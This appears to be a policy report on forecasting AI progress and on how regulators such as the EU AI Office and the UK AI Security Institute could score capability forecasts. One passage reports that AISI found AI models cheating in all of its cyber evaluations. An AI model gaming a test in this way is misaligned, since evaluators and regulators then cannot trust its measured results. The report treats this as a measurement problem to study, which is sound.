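People who expected growth faster than the trend have also been wrong. A thread in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compared GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a scenario whose fastest curve put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. Greenblatt had seen plausible arguments for a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's horizon, and revised his views accordingly.

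### A survey of people who expected fast progress

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast the best AI scores at the end of 2025. They leaned toward expecting rapid change, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The research group Epoch AI helped analyze the answers.

| Test | Record around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
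|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, apart from the one for Cybench, which was 20 points too low. The same people did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

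They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, although three questions are too few to prove much. The weapons forecast is the kind a regulator would most want, and many forecasters had doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise.

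People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-run forecasts as people who expected them later. As in the XPT, short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run view to trust.

### Which mistakes an organization could correct

Underrating a steady trend is the easiest mistake to fix. An organization can calculate a trend forecast for every question with past data and require a reason for departing from it. Epoch AI found that some of the low forecasts for Cybench came from people who had not extended existing trends. Showing forecasters the history isn't enough, since LEAP already does so. Averaging the panel's forecast with the trend forecast would be safer. This would not have corrected the revenue forecast, because many forecasters assumed that revenue would triple at most, and tripling the true starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

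An organization can also check for bias by tracking the direction of its revisions, since unbiased forecasters should revise upward about as often as downward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one carried out in 2023. LEAP's panelists have since raised their estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs about twice as much as experts. One revision may reflect news, but repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that the forecasts are lagging behind the news.

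Mistakes about thresholds can be partly corrected, because they often come from how the question was designed. LEAP could have asked separately when AI would produce a proof that mathematicians accept and when the Clay institute would recognize it. The LiveCodeBench forecast would have depended less on two or three problems if the test had contained 150. Other thresholds become hard or impossible to measure. Nobody could score the AI Digest survey's fourth question about OpenAI's danger ratings, which covered persuasion, after the company dropped that category. METR warns that its measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. A regulator that ties a rule to a 20-hour horizon may have no test that can show whether a model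 has crossed it.

No procedure can make up for a lack of similar past cases. A trend line predicted test scores well but was little help in predicting when a particular theorem would be proved, and it cannot show whether the trend is about to change. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress would be if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median was 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Their agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right, because nobody has seen such an acceleration. LEAP now asks similar questions about policy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimate when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, and an agency that answers such a question may also influence the outcome.

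## How an AI governance body could build forecasting skill

Public bodies that oversee advanced AI already have to act on forecasts. The European Union asks AI companies to predict when their models will become more dangerous, and its AI Office has to judge those predictions. Other bodies publish trends, scenarios and warnings, but few give numeric probabilities or score their earlier predictions.

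### The EU's request for dates

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

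Each company writes a safety framework that divides the main risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, into tiers according to what a model can do. At least one tier has to be beyond the model's current abilities. The company then estimates when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and may draw on surveys or forecasts that several companies produce together. The company has to justify its estimates and state its assumptions.

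The AI Office could score a probability distribution, but not a time range given without a probability, because "between 2027 and 2029" may mean that the company is 50% sure or 95% sure. Asking for 80% ranges would fix this with little extra effort, since about eight in ten of them should then contain the actual date.

The code is just as loose about harm. It requires companies to estimate how probable and severe a harm is, but they may answer with words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". Such answers would repeat the problem that left 44% of the forecasts in the Canadian follow-up study too vague to score. AI Frontiers still counts the requirement as an advance, because companies previously only compared test results with thresholds.

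One clause in the code comes close to requiring a track record. When a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Nobody can know that accuracy without keeping old estimates and checking them. The ten commitments in the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarizes, do not mention such a check. A sample framework that METR wrote for companies lists the "historical accuracy of our capability predictions" among the things a margin should cover. METR's later *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a separate section for estimated dates.

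The public knows little about what companies have predicted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but gives no date or probability for reaching any of them. The AI Office may know more, since companies that follow the code must give it their full frameworks within five business days of confirming them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request information, began on 2 August 2026.

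Outsiders have so far graded AI companies on their safety frameworks and not on the accuracy of their predictions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A company could score well on these criteria even if every date it predicted was wrong.

### What other bodies publish

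The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every eight months, but warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast". Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, cut the estimate to 4.7 months and reported that two newer models had already exceeded that trend too. It again said that the fitted curve was not a prediction.

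Readers will use a trend line as a forecast however it is labelled. AISI came closer than most bodies to checking its own record, because it published its old estimate next to the new results. If it had also given a probability for the next result, it could have scored its own accuracy.

The British government also uses scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from a slowdown to a "take-off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work, but does not assess how likely they are. Departments use the scenarios to test whether a policy would still work in different futures. The office argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by gathering data or calculating probabilities.

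That argument is sound for a question nobody can define yet, but it doesn't apply to every question in the document. The same document says that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, which is a forecast without a number. Its five futures also fall into three paths for AI's abilities, and by 2030 people should be able to tell roughly which path came true. An official could put a probability on each path and still use the scenarios for planning. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, similarly recommends numeric estimates where risk managers can model a risk, and scenarios where the error bars would be unacceptably wide.

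The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expresses probabilities in words. Its paper *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. On the British government's scale that phrase means 80% to 90%, but the sentence has no date and no measure of speed, so the forecast can't be checked against events. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* makes projections about the threat up to 2028.

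International bodies mostly borrow their forecasts. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 with the help of more than 100 experts, found AI's overall path "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The report took its scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* sets out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress.

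The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. In July 2026 it and AISI found that the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks, but this finding is not a forecast. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to summarize existing research every year, and forecasting is not among the panel's stated tasks.

| Body | What it says about the future | Numeric probabilities | Scoring |
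|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Collects companies' dates for reaching higher tiers | Optional for companies | The code does not require it |
| AISI | Trends in test results | No | Compares old trends with new results, without a score |
| Government Office for Science | Five scenarios for 2030 | No | None possible |
| NCSC | Threat assessments | In words | Wording too loose |
| International AI Safety Report | Scenarios and forecasts from outside bodies | From outside forecasters | Left to those forecasters |
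| CAISI | Comparisons of current models | No | Nothing to score |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly summary of research | Not part of its task | Not part of its task |

### What to build, and how good the evidence is

Any of these bodies could adopt the practices that helped other forecasters. The evidence varies widely between practices, and almost none of it comes from AI regulators.

| Component | Main evidence | Strength |
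|---|---|---|
| Numeric probabilities | Analysts who used only words were about as accurate, but readers lost much of that accuracy | Strong for scoring, weak for accuracy |
| Register of questions with resolution rules | Every tournament needed one; no trial has isolated its effect | Indirect |
| Scoring against baselines | Individuals in the 2022 tournament on existential risk failed to beat simple rules | Strong as a check |
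| Selected forecasters | Elite crowds beat ordinary ones on politics; superforecasters trailed specialists on AI | Strong for politics, weak for AI |
| Training | Randomized trial; 8% lower error for people working alone | Strong, small effect |
| Teams | Randomized trial; 18% lower error | Strong |
| Combination | A crowd's average is never worse than its average member | Strong, but weaker when members share sources |
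| AI forecasters | Level with professionals on public questions a few months ahead | Strong at short range, absent at long range |
| Separation from policy staff | Fiscal councils reduced some budget errors | Moderate |
| Feedback | Weather forecasters improved with it, in a study without a comparison group | Moderate |

A small unit could combine these in one routine.

1. A question writer turns a policy worry into a question with a closing date, a source that will settle it and a rule for doubtful cases, and enters it in the register.
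2. A statistician records a baseline before anyone forecasts, either the base rate or the continuation of the trend.
3. Staff, outside specialists and several AI forecasters each give a probability without seeing the others'.
4. The people discuss their reasons and revise, and the unit records the median.
5. Someone who made no forecast settles the question and sends every forecaster their score.

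Writing the rules will probably take the most skill. Suppose the register had included a question in April 2026 on whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete "Cooling Tower", one of AISI's two simulated cyberattacks. The version AISI tested first could not, but a newer version did in 3 of 10 attempts. Whoever wrote the rule would have needed to specify the version, the number of attempts and the limit on tokens (units of text), since AISI caps most of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and finds that models do better with more. They would also have needed to decide whether a solution counts if the model cheated, since AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

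The forecasting team should have a different mix of people from a political forecasting team. Specialists were more accurate than superforecasters on AI in 2022, but both were too cautious, so the team would want both and should not expect either to replace trend extrapolation. AI forecasting systems raise a separate problem, because most of the good ones use models from the companies the body oversees. It isn't clear whether these models are biased about their makers, but the body could test this by comparing rival companies' models on questions about each maker.

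Forecasters have to be independent of policy staff when choosing questions as well as when answering them. If the officials who wrote a rule can drop the question of whether it worked, the record will look better than it should.

Companies could also get feedback on their forecasts. Suppose a developer predicted it would reach three successive tiers in 24, 18 and 12 months, and reached them in 12, 9 and 6. When it next predicts 16 months, the AI Office should prepare for eight. Three results are too few to be sure of this correction, but predicting too late a date is the dangerous kind of error, and the code includes a safety margin for this purpose. Companies may have reasons to predict late dates, because an early date invites earlier scrutiny, much as finance ministries have reasons to predict growth. Publishing a comparison with other companies' estimates would make such a bias harder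 to hide.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the unit wants to know whether its team is more accurate than an AI forecaster it could rent. Both answer the same questions, and for each one the unit subtracts the team's Brier score from the AI forecaster's. The differences average 0.02 in the team's favor, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A gap of 0.02 is worth having, since it is roughly how much a Brier score worsens when every stated probability misses the true frequency by 14 percentage points (0.14² ≈ 0.02).

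After n questions the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n. The usual test at the 5% level finds a winner when the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. So

0.02 = 2.8 × 0.15/√n

n = (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21² = 441

At 100 resolved questions a year, that takes almost four and a half years.

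| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed | Time at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 9 months |
| 0.03 | 196 | 2 years |
| 0.02 | 441 | 4.4 years |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 18 years |

A unit could therefore spot a large difference in accuracy within its first year, such as one large enough to show that a forecaster should not be on the team. Staff at the Bank of England had spent about three years in their roles on average. With similar turnover, many of the unit's forecasters would leave before it could detect a gap of 0.02. Comparing procedures is a better use of the record, because they remain when staff leave.

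The calculation also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If they come in groups of five about the same model, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the unit needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many questions, or about 970.

The EU's dates alone will not supply enough estimates. If twelve companies each estimated one date for each of the four main risks every year, they would produce 48 estimates a year and take about nine years to reach 441. Most of those estimates would also depend on the same underlying progress.

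### Short questions and old ones

A unit can get faster answers by asking about events that will be settled soon and bear on the risk it cares about. Instead of asking when AI will be able to attack a power grid, it could ask whether AISI's next estimate of the doubling time will fall below four months, or whether an open model will complete "Cooling Tower" by June. If it asked 50 such questions a month, each resolving within three months, it would have its 441 results in about a year.

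A team that forecasts test scores well may not forecast attacks well. If the correlation between the two skills across teams is 0.5, and the teams differ by similar amounts in both, a team that leads by 0.02 on questions about test scores should expect to lead by only 0.01 on questions about attacks. Nobody has measured that correlation for AI. Tests also limit which questions can be scored. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite cannot settle a question about a 40-hour task.

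Back-testing, or trying a method on questions whose answers are already known, is faster still. It can't test people who know the answers, but it can test a fixed rule, or an AI forecaster whose training ended before the events and whose search tool returns only documents from before them.

AISI's figures allow a small back-test of its estimates of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. In its suite, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% chance of success at tasks that took experts 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. That would take 39 months at the doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, eight months, and 23 months at its February estimate of 4.7 months. By May 2026, eight months later, GPT-5.5 was solving five of the six tasks estimated at more than eight hours on every attempt, and Mythos Preview was solving all six.

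Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI relies partly on experts' estimates of how long they take. Still, progress came more than a year earlier than both trend lines predicted. METR's sample framework had suggested a similar threshold for a risk tier, a 50% success rate on cyber challenges that take a median expert eight hours. A company that adopted that tier in late 2025 and used AISI's trend to predict when models would reach it would have planned its safeguards for the wrong year.

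This back-test has the usual weakness that someone picked the case after seeing the result. A unit should run a rule on every series it holds, including those where progress slowed. Even then, a rule that fits 2025 may not fit 2027. Back-tests are best for discarding bad methods with little effort. The unit can then use the short live questions to compare the remaining methods.

### Forecasts that change what happens

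In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dynamic Business' *A polite AI slowdown from Anthropic* reports that the company wanted to protect the model better and improve its alignment work. A forecaster who had projected the model's arrival from the company's normal pace would have been wrong because the company chose to wait. When the forecaster is a regulator, its own forecast may prompt a company to make that choice.

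Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of passing a risk tier by the summer if nobody reacts. The developer slows down when the regulator sounds worried, so that publishing a probability f cuts the chance by the fraction f/2. If the regulator publishes 60%, the chance drops to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and the forecast was too high. A forecast that allows for its own effect has to satisfy

f = 0.6 × (1 − f/2)

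which gives f = 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Publishing 46% brings the chance down to 46%.

Sometimes no single forecast can be accurate, because the forecast changes what the regulator does. Suppose the regulator will order a delay whenever its forecast reaches 50%, and a delay cuts the chance from 60% to 20%. Any forecast of 50% or more makes the true chance 20%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%. In that case the regulator can publish both numbers, 60% without an order and 20% with one, as an analyst can with a warning.

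The register can record whether the regulator acted, and over many questions the forecasts that assumed action and those that assumed no action will each build up a score. But the comparison will be skewed, because regulators tend to act on the worrying cases and never see what would have happened otherwise. For minor questions, the unit could seal a random half of its forecasts until the questions resolve. The sealed half would show how accurate the team is, and the difference between the halves would show how much publication changes behavior. Nobody should withhold a forecast of serious harm for an experiment.

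### Rare events, secrets, politics and turnover

The harms that matter most to an AI governance body are rare, which makes forecasts of them hard to score. If the true chance of a disaster is 3% per question, forecasters who say 1% and 3% differ by only 0.0004 in average score, and by the formula above it takes about 2,300 questions to tell them apart. Splitting the estimate into steps partly solves this. For example, if there is a 50% chance that a model can help build a weapon, a 10% chance that someone then tries and a 5% chance that they succeed, the overall chance is 0.25%. The unit can score the first number against test results within months. The other two remain guesses, but everyone can see which part of the estimate has a track record.

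Much of the best evidence is confidential, such as AISI's tests of unreleased models and the unredacted frameworks that the AI Office reads. A body can keep one public and one secret register of forecasts, and publish only the average score of the secret one. AI forecasters are harder to use here because a vendor's system would have to see the documents, but the body could run an open model on its own machines. AISI found that on cyber tasks, recent open models match closed models from four to seven months earlier. If the lag is the same for forecasting, the body would lose roughly 4 to 6 points per question, since new models had been adding 0.9 points a month in Metaculus's contests. A good set procedure around the model was worth 5 to 11 points, which might make up the loss.

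Pressure from ministers will be strongest where the forecast is least welcome, such as on whether a national AI champion is close to a dangerous tier. The experience of fiscal councils suggests that independence helps somewhat, but only after years. Publishing on fixed dates and forbidding anyone to delete questions from the register would make interference visible even where these rules could not stop it. Neither rule helps much if the government can cut the unit's budget. An independent body's own mistakes can also harm it, as the resignation of the head of Britain's budget forecaster in 2025 shows.

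Staff turnover ended several earlier systems, including Google's first prediction market, which depended on its founders. A register of forecasts helps because a newcomer can read what the unit predicted in 2026 and what happened. A legal duty to publish scores every year would help more, because someone would have to take over the work when staff left. The EU could add this duty to the yearly review companies already make of their frameworks.

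### Building it, buying it or responding faster

An outside supplier is cheaper than a new unit and already has a record. The top entrants in one Metaculus contest spent $1.40 a question, and at that rate AI forecasts on 600 questions a year would cost about $840. A human panel costs more. LEAP pays each expert $2,000 a year, so its 339 experts cost up to $678,000 before any staff or prizes. Public bodies can also share the work. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago worked with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of AI's effect on the American economy.

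Outside suppliers can't see confidential test results, and they won't know which threshold would change a minister's mind. The International AI Safety Report and the Chicago project both drew on the Forecasting Research Institute, and if more bodies do the same, their agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems. A governance body could sensibly buy forecasts on public questions from more than one supplier, and keep a few staff in-house to choose questions, handle confidential evidence and score everyone, including the suppliers.

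The more serious alternative is to spend the money on reacting quickly. AISI says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, but it still tells organizations to strengthen their security now. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, a rule that requires no prediction.

To see how the two approaches interact, suppose that once AI passes some threshold, attacks cost $10 million a month until defenses are ready.

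| | No warning | Reliable warning six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses take 12 months | $120 million | $60 million |
| Defenses take 3 months | $30 million | $0 |

Faster defenses save $90 million without any forecast, while the warning alone saves $60 million. If the organization already has faster defenses, the warning saves it only another $30 million. Real warnings are less reliable than this one, and acting on false alarms costs money, which strengthens the case for speed.

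The table assumes that defenses can get four times as fast, and the case for forecasting rests on preparations that can't be sped up that much. A government can patch its own servers in days, but passing a law or training inspectors takes years. Regulators also can't recall a model once a company releases it for anyone to download, so they have to prepare beforehand. AISI's measurements help here, since a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is likely to reach an open one four to seven months later. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so a body that relies on it would need to forecast how fast it is shrinking.
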